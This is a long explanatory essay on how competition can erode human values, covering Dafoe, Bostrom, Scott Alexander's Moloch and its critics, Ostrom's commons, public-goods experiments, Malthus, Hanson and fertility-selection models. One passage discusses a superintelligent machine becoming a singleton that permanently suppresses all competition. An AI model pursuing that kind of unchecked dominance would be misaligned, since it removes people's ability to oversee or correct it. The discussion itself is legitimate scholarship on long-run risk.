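# Multipolar traps, competitive value erosion and the race for cosmic resources

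## The claim that competition wears away what people value

Value erosion is the lasting loss, through competition, of things that most of the competitors would have chosen to keep. Writers on the subject worry about losing leisure, privacy, friendship, kindness and even conscious experience. The political scientist Allan Dafoe named the process in *AI Governance* (2020). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), how intelligent life might keep growing richer and more complex while losing everything that makes it worth having.

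Dafoe began with a narrower problem, which is that developers racing each other to build powerful AI have a reason to skimp on safety because it slows them down. He then generalised that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice the value. He suggests that privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly may be present-day examples. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds the example of the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took to a hearing in Congress. Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up the company by warning that a break-up would strengthen Chinese firms. Similar arguments are common in politics, where people say they must give up something they value because their rivals won't keep it.

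### The premises

Over decades this is a complaint about policy. Over centuries or longer it becomes a much larger claim, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents differ. Some spend part of their resources on things that bring no competitive return, and others spend less on them or nothing.
2. Those who give such things up grow faster, in wealth, numbers or territory.
3. The difference persists. Heirs, copies and imitators behave as their forerunners did.
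4. For a very long time, no power above the agents stops or redirects the process.
5. Therefore almost all resources end up with agents that have given those things up.

An agent here is anything that makes decisions and holds resources, such as a person, a firm, a state or a machine. The first three premises are the ordinary conditions for selection, which biologists call variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Selection is a change in the mix of a population because some inherited or copied traits spread faster than others. The conditions can be met without genes, for example when a firm opens branches modelled on itself or a sect raises its children in the faith. A practice can also become less common without anyone dying. Dafoe, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes pressure from a fitter group eventually reaching all the others, who either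 adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

Each condition can fail. If all agents gave up the same amount, competition could not change the mix of agents. If misers' children spent as freely as anyone else's, miserliness would build fortunes without spreading. And if the benefits of play, in health, trust or new ideas, make up for the resources it uses, playful agents lose nothing by it. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of ways the human future could fail, Bostrom accepts that play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful. He worries that nothing guarantees that what is useful will continue to match what people care about. The second premise is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ for play, honesty and consciousness.

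### How fast a small advantage works

Suppose the slower type's resources grow at a steady rate *g* per year, and the faster type's at *g* + *d*. If they start with S₀ and F₀, then after *t* years they hold

S = S₀ · e^(gt) and F = F₀ · e^((g+d)t).

Dividing one by the other gives

F/S = (F₀/S₀) · e^(dt).

The common rate *g* cancels out, so the economy's overall growth rate does not affect the mix of types. Only the gap *d* matters, and it multiplies the faster type's odds by e^(dt).

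A type that starts with 1% of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest will hold half of everything after about 460 years. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(0.01*t*) over *t* years, so the two are equal when e^(0.01*t*) = 99, or *t* = ln(99)/0.01. An observer could easily miss the early growth, because the faster type holds less than 3% after a century and only about 9% after 230 years. It reaches 99% about 460 years after the halfway mark.

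| Advantage in growth per year | Years to reach half, starting from 1% | Years to reach half, starting from one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 1,380 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 138 |

Ruthless agents would take ten times as long to become dominant if their advantage were a tenth as large, but only three times as long if their starting share were ten thousand times smaller, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. Their rarity is therefore little reassurance. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would copy themselves many times over and forgo leisure if they could gain by it, and by this calculation a handful of them would be enough to become dominant eventually.

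Ordinary spending choices can produce a one-point gap in growth rates. If two investors both earn 5% a year and one reinvests everything, that investor's wealth grows at 5%. If the other spends a fifth of the returns on music and holidays, their wealth grows at 4%.

It is hard to believe that the gap would stay the same for 460 years. When *d* varies, the logarithm of the odds changes by the sum of the yearly gaps, so a habit that has an advantage for one century and an equal disadvantage for the next ends up as common as it was at the start. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that something like this protects the modern world, because technology changes too quickly for any set of institutions to keep its advantage long enough to displace the rest. Assadi adds that this protection would end if technological change slowed or stopped.

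Leaky inheritance also weakens the result. Suppose a fraction *m* of the faster type's resources passes each year to owners with slower habits, such as heirs with other interests. The odds *r* = F/S then change at the rate (*d* − *m*)*r* − *m*r², and settle where the faster type's share is 1 − *m*/*d*. With an advantage of one point and a leak of a quarter of a point, the faster type levels off at three quarters. If the leak is as large as the advantage, its share falls toward zero. Bostrom describes a leak in the opposite direction, in which people who love life for its own sake may, over the ages, lose the taste for it or have children who never had it. Such drift adds to the effect of selection unless at least as many people convert the other way.

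Foresight, on the other hand, could make the outcome happen sooner. A state that expects to lose its position because of its generous policies may drop them before any rival overtakes it.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and enjoy activities for their own sake "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for a flourishing life. Such agents could lose in two ways. They could gradually lose what they own to competitors until they have nothing left to live on and die out, which is how one species usually displaces another. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing.

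The growth example above is a case of a shrinking share. If the slower type's resources grow at 2% a year and the faster type's at 3%, the slower type owns 1% of everything after about 920 years. By then its holdings are some 96 million times what they were at the start, and nobody has taken anything from it.

Growth on that scale cannot last. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of time, while unchecked reproduction is exponential. Once the total stops growing, one side can expand only at the other's expense, so Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on property rights. If someone enforced them almost perfectly across cosmic distances, the less competitive would decline only as a share of the total. Otherwise, he fears they would go extinct. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects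 the more productive side to gain on balance.

He is less sure that eudaemonic agents would go extinct than the comparison with species might suggest, because advanced agents, unlike plants, could form alliances. They might even find ways to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, in which case some of the eudaemonic agents could survive a long struggle as members of the winning coalition.

Bostrom says a shrinking share is a disaster even for people who are safe and rich, because of everything they never get to use. He likens the fast growers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. Two years earlier he was more guarded, saying that it depended on how much potential is wasted. I think the disagreement is about whether to count only how well off people are or also the resources they never get to use.

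If only 1% of the reachable universe went to good lives, the total is so vast that this would be enough for someone who wants good lives to continue, but it would be a 99% loss for someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go to them.

### Waste, and the selection of values

Competition can lead to a bad end by two routes, which call for different remedies.

Negative-sum competition is rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made. Two states that each spend a tenth of their income on weapons may end up as secure, relative to each other, as if neither had bought any. Bostrom (2005) notes in *What is a Singleton?* that such races are costly even when no war follows. A multipolar trap is a situation in which several rivals each gain by giving up something they all value, so that all of them lose it. Neglect can lead to a similar loss.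 Bostrom imagines a million people who all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future. Each sees that one contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so such agents die out, although all of the people would have preferred to pay into a fund to preserve them.

Agreement can end this waste because all the parties want it to end and can share whatever they save. They may still distrust each other's promises or misjudge each other's strength, and these obstacles can be severe.

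Competition can favour some values over others even when no resources are wasted. Suppose that, of the two investors described earlier, the one who reinvests everything cares only about the size of the portfolio. Even if property is safe and neither investor cheats or spends anything on defence, the music-lover's share still shrinks, by the arithmetic above. The two would struggle to reach a deal, because slowing the expander down would take away the only thing the expander wants, and offering more resources as compensation would speed up the drift the deal was meant to stop. A rival who wanted resources to build cathedrals would be easier to deal with, since such a person might gladly expand more slowly and have more left to build with.

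Agreement may therefore fail here, though it could still be useful. The other agents could agree among themselves to tax or restrain the expander, but that would be coercion, because the expander never consents. The music-lover can also act alone, by reinvesting everything now and listening later. If agents with good values can always copy a rival's winning strategy in this way (the strategy-stealing assumption), their values put them at no disadvantage in the race, and the second premise fails.

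One kind of competition can also turn into the other. A race between careful developers is negative-sum at first, since each would rather that all of them took their time. But if it runs for generations, the field may consist of organisations whose leaders no longer miss what their predecessors gave up, and nobody will be left who wants a treaty to slow down. Assadi similarly argues that even if competition eventually ended and people could choose their future, they would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

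### Why writers call it an existential risk

Existential risk is usually defined, following Bostrom, as the risk of an outcome that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Value erosion falls under the second half of the definition, so it could qualify even if nobody died. Bostrom sorted such disasters partly by speed, calling the sudden ones "bangs" and some of the slow ones "whimpers", and he put the erosion of core values by evolution among the whimpers. He still considered it a present concern, because the process may be impossible to halt once it is under way, and choices made soon could decide whether it starts.

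The label fits only if the outcome is bad, and an unchosen future is not bad by definition. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term does not cover compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, or contests that people set up on purpose, such as elections. An evolutionary future might turn out rather well. It is an existential catastrophe only if it falls dramatically short of what was possible, and Assadi gives two reasons to think that it could. The best attainable future may be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to expect a perfect match between what spreads and what is good. There is some match, since the present world contains a great deal that is good and evolution produced much of it.

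Bostrom argues that a type doesn't deserve to win just because it is fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result.

How well the label fits also depends on its definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion unclear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. This choice matters for a slow process. If erosion was always the most likely course, expected value was low from the start and may never drop sharply, even though the potential is still lost.

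The fourth premise is that no higher power intervenes. One such power would be a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-maker at the highest level can fend off threats to its supremacy and control things like taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could steer evolution for long.

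### A possibility rather than a forecast

The obvious objection is that technology and military rivalry have advanced together for centuries, yet many people are freer and better off than their ancestors were. Dafoe replies that earlier technological revolutions did not all improve people's lives, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more productive and states grew strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaced that labour, and governments no longer needed their citizens' support, competition might stop rewarding treating people well. This explains how the trend could reverse, but it is not evidence that it will.

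Bostrom argues against the "Panglossian" confidence that evolution, having brought us this far, will keep leading somewhere good. He says he is not predicting the outcome. Part of his argument is that our past success is weak evidence that the process is reliable. Suppose life died out before producing any observers on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success, as we do. And even if past progress was nearly inevitable, the conditions that produced it could change.

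Assadi declines to defend any particular probability, but argues that to dismiss the possibility, one would need to be very confident that a world government, strong coordination among several powers or a lasting advantage for defenders will stop the process.

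## Scott Alexander's catalogue of multipolar traps

The best-known collection of everyday cases is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It describes fourteen situations in which people keep producing results that hardly any of them want, from arms races to the demand for college degrees. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who blamed Moloch for the prisons, smokestacks and asylums of modern life. Alexander likes the name as a metaphor because it draws attention to the fact that nobody is in charge, and because people in these situations also sacrifice what they love most in exchange for power.

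In Alexander's account, competitors who refuse to give up something they value die out or go bankrupt, while the survivors end up in roughly the same position relative to each other as before. Then a chance arises to gain an edge by giving up something else, and the process repeats until they have nothing left to give up.

One of his examples starts with a few rats on an island full of food, where they have time to compose works of art. They breed until they number ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and then some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to bring it back dies out. A sect that limits itself to two young per couple, or rations the island's nuts, also dies out.

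In another example, families compete for houses near good schools. A family with two incomes can outbid a family with one, so in more and more families both parents work. In the end the same families live in the same houses, but the parents have less time at home.

Some of the traps that Alexander treats as a single process cause waste, while others select which values survive. The two-income trap is wasteful, and every family in it would gain from a rule against second jobs. The island rats show the selection of values, since the rats that forage have stopped caring about art and have no reason to want an agreement to protect it.

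### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example has numbers. A thousand firms own identical fish farms on one lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm lowers the earnings of every farm by $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *n* farms run without filters, the monthly profits are

with a filter: 700 − *n*

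without a filter: 1,000 − *n*.

| Farms without filters | Profit of a farm with a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose that *k* of the other 999 owners pollute. An owner who keeps the filter earns 700 − *k* dollars. An owner who removes it adds one more polluting farm and earns 1,000 − (*k* + 1), or 999 − *k*, dollars. Removing the filter therefore earns an owner an extra $299, however many others pollute. It also costs each of the other 999 owners $1, so the owners together lose $700 each time one of them removes a filter.

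In the story, an owner called Steve is the first to stop filtering, and he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him. By the time four hundred have done so, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everyone filtered, so he persuades people to sign a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and others begin to abandon the pact.

The pact is worthwhile even without Mike. If *m* owners filter and the rest pollute, each of the *m* earns *m* − 300 dollars, so any pact with more than 300 members leaves them better off than if nobody filtered. But outsiders earn *m* dollars, $300 more than members, so a member who expects the pact to survive without them will want to leave.

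That makes the lake harder to fix than the imaginary country Alexander opens with. Its citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who stops, objects or fails to enforce the rules. They all hate the system but obey it because they expect the others to enforce it. If they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, whereas each fish farmer would still be tempted to remove his filter after everyone had installed one.

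### What has held the races back

Most people live far above subsistence, which is odd if such traps are everywhere. Alexander gives four reasons why they do, and he expects technology to weaken each one.

Alexander compares the present to a dead whale reaching the sea floor. The first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, but their descendants eventually finish it. Humanity's wealth has similarly grown faster than its population, so people can spend time on art, philosophy and love without losing everything to those who don't. This surplus lasts only while the population grows slowly. Minds that could copy themselves like software might use it up very quickly.

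The limits of the human body also restrain competition. A slave-owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them, so competition between slave-owners stops short of the worst possible treatment. Stimulants and tracking devices could move that limit, and replacing the slaves with robots would remove it. Pregnancy also slows down any group that tries to take over by having children. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, has calculated that if 2% of the population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half the population after three generations. The movement's own literature admits that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, fewer than two of a couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink.

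Alexander's third restraint is that firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall too far, or Americans won't buy the coffee, and it can't treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. But this protects only what customers and workers value and can see. If the owners find a pesticide that raises yields and secretly makes customers ill, they will use it. If five people apply for every job, wages will fall. If a machine picks coffee more cheaply than people do, the owners no longer need to please any workers. Alexander thinks machines will eventually replace almost all workers, and that people without wages will have little influence as customers either. He expects better propaganda to damage democracy in a similar way, by letting politicians win votes without governing well.

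That leaves coordination, by which he means agreements plus some way of enforcing them. Governments coordinate people, and so do schools, guilds, churches and groups of students who shun cheats. The people who run these institutions compete for jobs and votes, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own. The internet makes it easier to organise, but Alexander worries more about technologies that let people trade in ways no authority can trace or stop. He also points out that coordination fails if the people who want it hold less than half of the available force, and a superintelligent machine would hold more than everyone else combined.

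### From a walled garden to a superintelligence

"The opposite of a trap is a garden," Alexander writes, and a garden needs a gardener who can remove whatever would choke the rest. He considers an absolute monarch, who supposedly has no rivals left and can therefore act for the common good, but objects that the monarch may turn out to be Caligula or Stalin. He also considers a single well-run country that keeps out harmful ideas and bans dangerous research. Because its neighbours would do neither, the country would have to copy them, fall behind, or spend more and more of its wealth on defence.

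Alexander therefore wants a gardener with no rivals, and he draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for a candidate. A machine that could design better machines might improve so quickly that it left every competitor behind and could then suppress competition permanently. If it shared human values, those values would be safe. This plan depends on one machine getting far enough ahead to become a singleton. Alexander expects disaster if several competing machines improve at once.

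### How selfish the fish farmers would have to be

The blogger Artir answered Alexander point by point in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil. Artir's main complaint is that the people in Alexander's examples care only about themselves. Artir thinks they could escape most of the traps if they were 95% selfish instead of 100%.

The lake example can test this, if a 95% selfish owner is someone who minds another owner losing a dollar as much as losing five cents themselves. Removing a filter gains an owner $299 and costs the other owners a total of $999. A 95% selfish owner minds that damage as much as a personal loss of about $50, so they still remove the filter. They would keep it only if they cared about six times as much, at 30 cents on the dollar. Caring at five cents on the dollar would be enough on a much larger lake, where removing a filter cost six thousand other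 owners a dollar each.

Artir also argues that one-off dilemmas are rare, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly learn to cooperate. Suppose every owner filters until somebody cheats and then stops for good. The cheat earns $999 in the first month and nothing afterwards, but would have earned $1,400 by the end of the second month if everyone had kept filtering. The threat works if the other owners notice the cheating, but one cheat only reduces their profits from $700 to $699 each, which no fish farmer could distinguish from ordinary variation.

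Artir's best proposal is a contract in which the owners agree to run filters on condition that all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Mike can no longer stay out and profit from the others' restraint, because without his signature the contract doesn't take effect and he earns nothing. Once he has signed, a fine above $299 a month makes cheating unprofitable if it is sure to be imposed. Artir admits that Mike can still refuse to sign until the others pay him, and says the court would first have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake. In Nintil's *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a longer reply to the work from which Alexander took the fish farms, Artir also relies on well-defined property rights to deal with this kind of harm.

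A contract backed by a court combines agreement with enforcement, which is what Alexander asked for. Alexander and Artir disagree about who has to do the enforcing. Artir distinguishes government, which claims authority over everything in its territory, from governance, which can be small, specific and shared among many bodies. Artir would prefer a world full of governance of this kind to one run by a superintelligence.

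Some of Artir's objections are about facts. Artir argues that if governments competed for business by cutting regulation until nothing was left, every country would look like Hong Kong by now. Artir cites work by Wheeler on air pollution and by Prakash and Potoski on environmental standards as evidence against such a race to the bottom, and a study by Olney as some evidence for one in employment protection. On slavery, Alexander relied on a historian who thought that the system in the American South was inefficient, and that racist officials kept it brutal when gentler methods would have been more profitable. Artir replies that the economic historian Robert Fogel found the system efficient. If Fogel was right, the physical limits on cruelty protected slaves less than Alexander supposed.

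Artir leaves the futuristic cases, copyable minds and a badly designed superintelligence, as open problems, and claims only that people are fairly safe until those arrive. That is a large exception, since Alexander's forecast depends on what happens after the old restraints have gone.

### Commons that their users govern

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying real cases like the lake. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared cases from several countries and found that users of shared resources had often written and enforced their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. Many scholars had assumed that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government takes control or someone divides it into private property.

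Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, is one of her long-lived cases. In 1483 its residents signed an agreement to regulate their shared pastures, forests and wasteland. A rule from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came largely from private land, so the rule limited the herds without anyone having to calculate how much grazing the pasture could support. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of the fines, which gave him an incentive to catch violators. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the pastures.

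Ostrom found no single set of rules that worked everywhere. She did find eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share, and called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules on what users take and contribute suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
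5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

She also studied cases where self-government failed. At Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, different kinds of fishing and charter boats crowded into the same waters, and their owners never agreed on a way to share them.

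### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, isolated one feature whose effect is hard to separate from others in field cases. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing.

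The students played ten rounds under these rules and ten in which they could pay to reduce another member's earnings after seeing what the others had contributed. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were about 38% of the tokens without punishment and 85% with it. When the economists reshuffled the groups after every round, the averages were about 19% and 58%.

The players paid to punish others even when they were about to move to a new group, which selfish players would never have done. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more heavily the others punished that player. So Artir is right that ordinary people are not the purely selfish agents described in textbooks.

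Yet cooperation still decayed when they could not punish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces that decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than them. When enough people want to give slightly less than average, the average falls round by round. Contributions can fall towards zero even if few members of the group set out to exploit anyone, and small departures from selfishness are not enough to prevent it.

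### Few, identifiable and repeated players

A defender of Alexander can reply that villages and laboratory groups are the easy cases, because their members are few, can see what the others do and often expect to meet again. The traps Alexander fears involve millions of strangers, or states, or machines.

Repetition seems to matter less than the reply suggests, since punishment tripled contributions even in the reshuffled groups. Group size is not decisive either. The communities in *Governing the Commons* had between about 50 and 15,000 members, a range that easily includes a lake with a thousand farms. The owners can't detect a cheat from their own accounts, but an inspector who visited each farm could. In both Ostrom's villages and Fehr and Gächter's experiments with students, cooperation depended on being able to see who had done what and punish offenders. Where nobody can do those things,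 as in the untraceable markets that worry Alexander, neither study gives much reason to expect cooperation.

The reply is stronger about outsiders. A reader commenting on Artir's essay describes the fishers of Port Lameron in Canada, who claim water eleven miles along the coast and more than thirteen miles out to sea, and defend it against everyone else. The reader calls this coercion. Boundaries come first on Ostrom's list, and a group that restrains its own members has to keep out people who accept no restraint. The communities she studied also lived inside countries, whose governments could protect their rights or at least leave them alone. Rival states have no such government above them, and independent settlements in space might not either.

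Another problem is that competition could eliminate the habit of punishing over many generations. The students who paid to punish gave up money for the sake of a norm, and a habit that brings no return could die out unless groups with punishers outperform other groups by enough to make up for what the punishers lose. The experiments measured how people behave now, and can't show how their distant successors would behave.

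Artir suggests that even the rats' island could be divided into private plots, so that a family could limit its offspring and keep its own plot pleasant while the rest of the island filled up. Artir adds that this works only as long as the rats respect each other's rights. The families that didn't limit their offspring would soon be hungry, and they would far outnumber the families that did.

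## Farming, Malthus and falling birth rates

The nearest historical parallel to Alexander's island of rats is the spread of farming, which Assadi uses as a precedent for competition causing a change that nobody chose. Farming gets more food from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies had larger populations. As these societies grew and fought foragers over land, they tended to win. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

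Farmers could displace foragers without being healthier or better at fighting. If a valley can feed fifty foragers or a thousand farmers, the farmers can lose several battles and still outnumber the foragers. A band that foresaw this could match its neighbours' numbers only by farming too. Refusing would have worked only if everyone had refused, and Stone Age people had no way to make an agreement on that scale.

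### Whether foragers would have refused

Assadi says early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, citing work on skeletons by Larsen and by Lambert. Skeletons can show hardship because a child who goes hungry or falls seriously ill may stop growing for a while, which can leave lines in the tooth enamel and reduce adult height. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

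Skeletons can be misleading evidence of health, though, because an illness usually has to last some time before it marks bone. A person who died within a week may leave a cleaner skeleton than one who lived with the same illness for years. Anthropologists call this the osteological paradox. Some of the damaged skeletons in farmers' graves could be from people who survived illnesses that killed others quickly.

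Even if farmers were sicker, foragers might still have chosen farming. They may have cared more about stored food, or about staying in one place with more children. Farming may also have arrived in small steps that each looked sensible. A family that planted a little more after a bad year probably ate better the next year, and the crowding came generations later. Nobody chose the outcome in that case either, but it would have resulted as much from lack of foresight as from competition.

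Assadi says only that most people would "probably" not have chosen the change, and treats competition between communities as a plausible reading of the genetic evidence. I think the displacement is better supported than the claim about what people wanted. Farming is also a poor example of permanent loss, because it eventually led to societies far richer than any band of foragers.

### How a better harvest can leave people no better off

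Farming could make people more numerous without making them richer because of a mechanism that Thomas Robert Malthus described in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Readers still bring up the "Malthusian trap" whenever anyone discusses ancient agriculture, according to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog. It works like this:

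1. When people earn more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the population grows.
2. The supply of good land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before.
3. Income per person therefore falls as the population rises.
4. The population stops growing when average income only just sustains it. This is the Malthusian equilibrium.

Suppose a valley's harvest is *A*√*N*, where *N* is the number of people and *A* measures how good their farming methods are. Each person's share is then *A*/√*N*. If *A* is 10 and a person needs one unit of food to live, the population settles at 100. A better plough raises *A* to 12, so everyone has 1.2 units at first. The population then grows to 144, at which point the harvest is 44% larger than it was originally but each person is back to one unit. If a plague instead cuts the original 100 people to 64, the survivors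 have 1.25 units each until the population starts to recover, and their share falls back to one unit as it returns to 100.

Historians dispute how closely real economies followed this pattern, and some think living standards rose well above the minimum long before modern industry. But few doubt that something changed after about 1800. In the valley, income per person grows at the growth rate of *A* minus half that of the population. While methods improved very slowly, slight population growth was enough to absorb the gain. If methods improve by 2% a year, the population has to grow by 4% a year to offset the gain, doubling about every 17 years.

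Faster technical progress is only part of the explanation, because populations could have kept growing until progress slowed. Instead, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra income no longer led to more people. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Researchers have pointed to lower child mortality, higher incomes, better contraception and women's entry into paid work as causes, but Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, note considerable debate about which of these mattered.

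### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the escape from Malthusian poverty is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that wealth per person has been rising only because income has grown faster than population, and argues that this can't continue. If income doubled every century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. After just 233 doublings, or about 23,000 years, there would be one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. People may keep finding more valuable ways to arrange atoms, but it is hard to believe they could get that much value from each one.

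A population can keep growing as long as some group within it keeps having large families. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, who have grown much faster than the people around them. He expects such groups eventually to grow faster than the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

He borrows his title from the Aboriginal idea of a dreamtime in which a society's values and laws took shape. He calls our own era a dream time because wealth lets people hold false beliefs and "non-adaptive values" and still live long, comfortable lives. He also suggests that humans evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times, since allies and a good reputation are among the few investments that last until bad times. If he is right, much of what people fear losing to competition is a luxury of this one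 rich period.

Hanson didn't regard its end as a catastrophe. He expected our distant descendants to be "basically happy", though poor, and to look back on us as strange rich clowns. Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, he was less relaxed, writing that he had failed to notice how much faster culture was changing and hadn't thought much about how painful a return to strong selection might be.

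A reader of the original essay objected to the assumption that people will remain free to have as many children as they like, arguing that rulers tend to restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. Hanson's argument allows for such controls, but they would have to reach almost everywhere, because any region without them could fill up and send out settlers.

### A world with too few births

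At present, however, birth rates are falling. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the figure is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run without migration. The UN expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. These were still the UN's latest projections in October 2026.

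Some economists think even this is too high. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity probably fell below replacement for the first time in 2026. They find that country-specific trends now drive the decline, and that the trends are downward in 219 of 236 countries, with none of those levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056. Most of the fall has happened outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Large families used to be common in those places, which weakens the case for expecting high-fertility groups to restore growth.

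Hanson knew about the demographic transition, and his claim is about the very long run, so none of this refutes it. But the claim depends on selection bringing large families back.

### Whether large families will take over

In a 2014 paper, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist built two models of how this could happen. Each simulated person inherits a preference for many or few children from their parents, but picks up an actual way of life from the people around them. At the start, 80% would prefer a small family but have a large one, because nobody around them has a small family to copy. Once a few people set an example, small families spread quickly and the birth rate falls. The minority who want many children regardless then make up a growing share of each generation, and the birth rate recovers.

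Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that this recovery is inevitable in the first model, where children reliably take after their parents. Low fertility can last only if people keep inventing ways of life that favour small families, and each one attracts some of the descendants of people who resisted the earlier ones.

Collins and Page turned the idea into a forecast. The UN's method assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-run average. They replaced this with an equation from the study of inherited traits:

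change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − *f*).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child comes from. θ is larger because each family is counted once for every child in it. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but every child comes from a family of four. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences. Estimates for fertility in modern populations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

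They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. For that distribution θ is *f* + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, wherever it starts. In their projection, the world average reaches 2.21 births per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

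So far the opposite has happened. The UN's latest population projection for 2100 is more than a billion below even the lower of those two forecasts. Collins and Page had warned that new ways of life could delay the recovery, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. But Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that under this model fertility can only rise once the demographic transition is over, whereas in developed countries it has been falling for half a century.

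Their own argument turns on how many children keep their parents' habits. Suppose women of the high-fertility type have *F* daughters each, and a fraction *p* of those daughters grow up to be the same type. If nobody converts in the other direction, the type grows only if

*p* × *F* > 1.

If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay in the high-fertility type, each woman has only 0.96 daughters who stay, so the type shrinks even though its families are above replacement. Converts from the low-fertility type don't necessarily stop the decline. Arenberg and colleagues model a case in which low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility type. The population settles at about three quarters high-fertility women and still shrinks by more than 1% a generation. Mothers with many children would tend to have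 daughters with many children throughout, so a researcher who measured that link might wrongly conclude that the population would start to grow.
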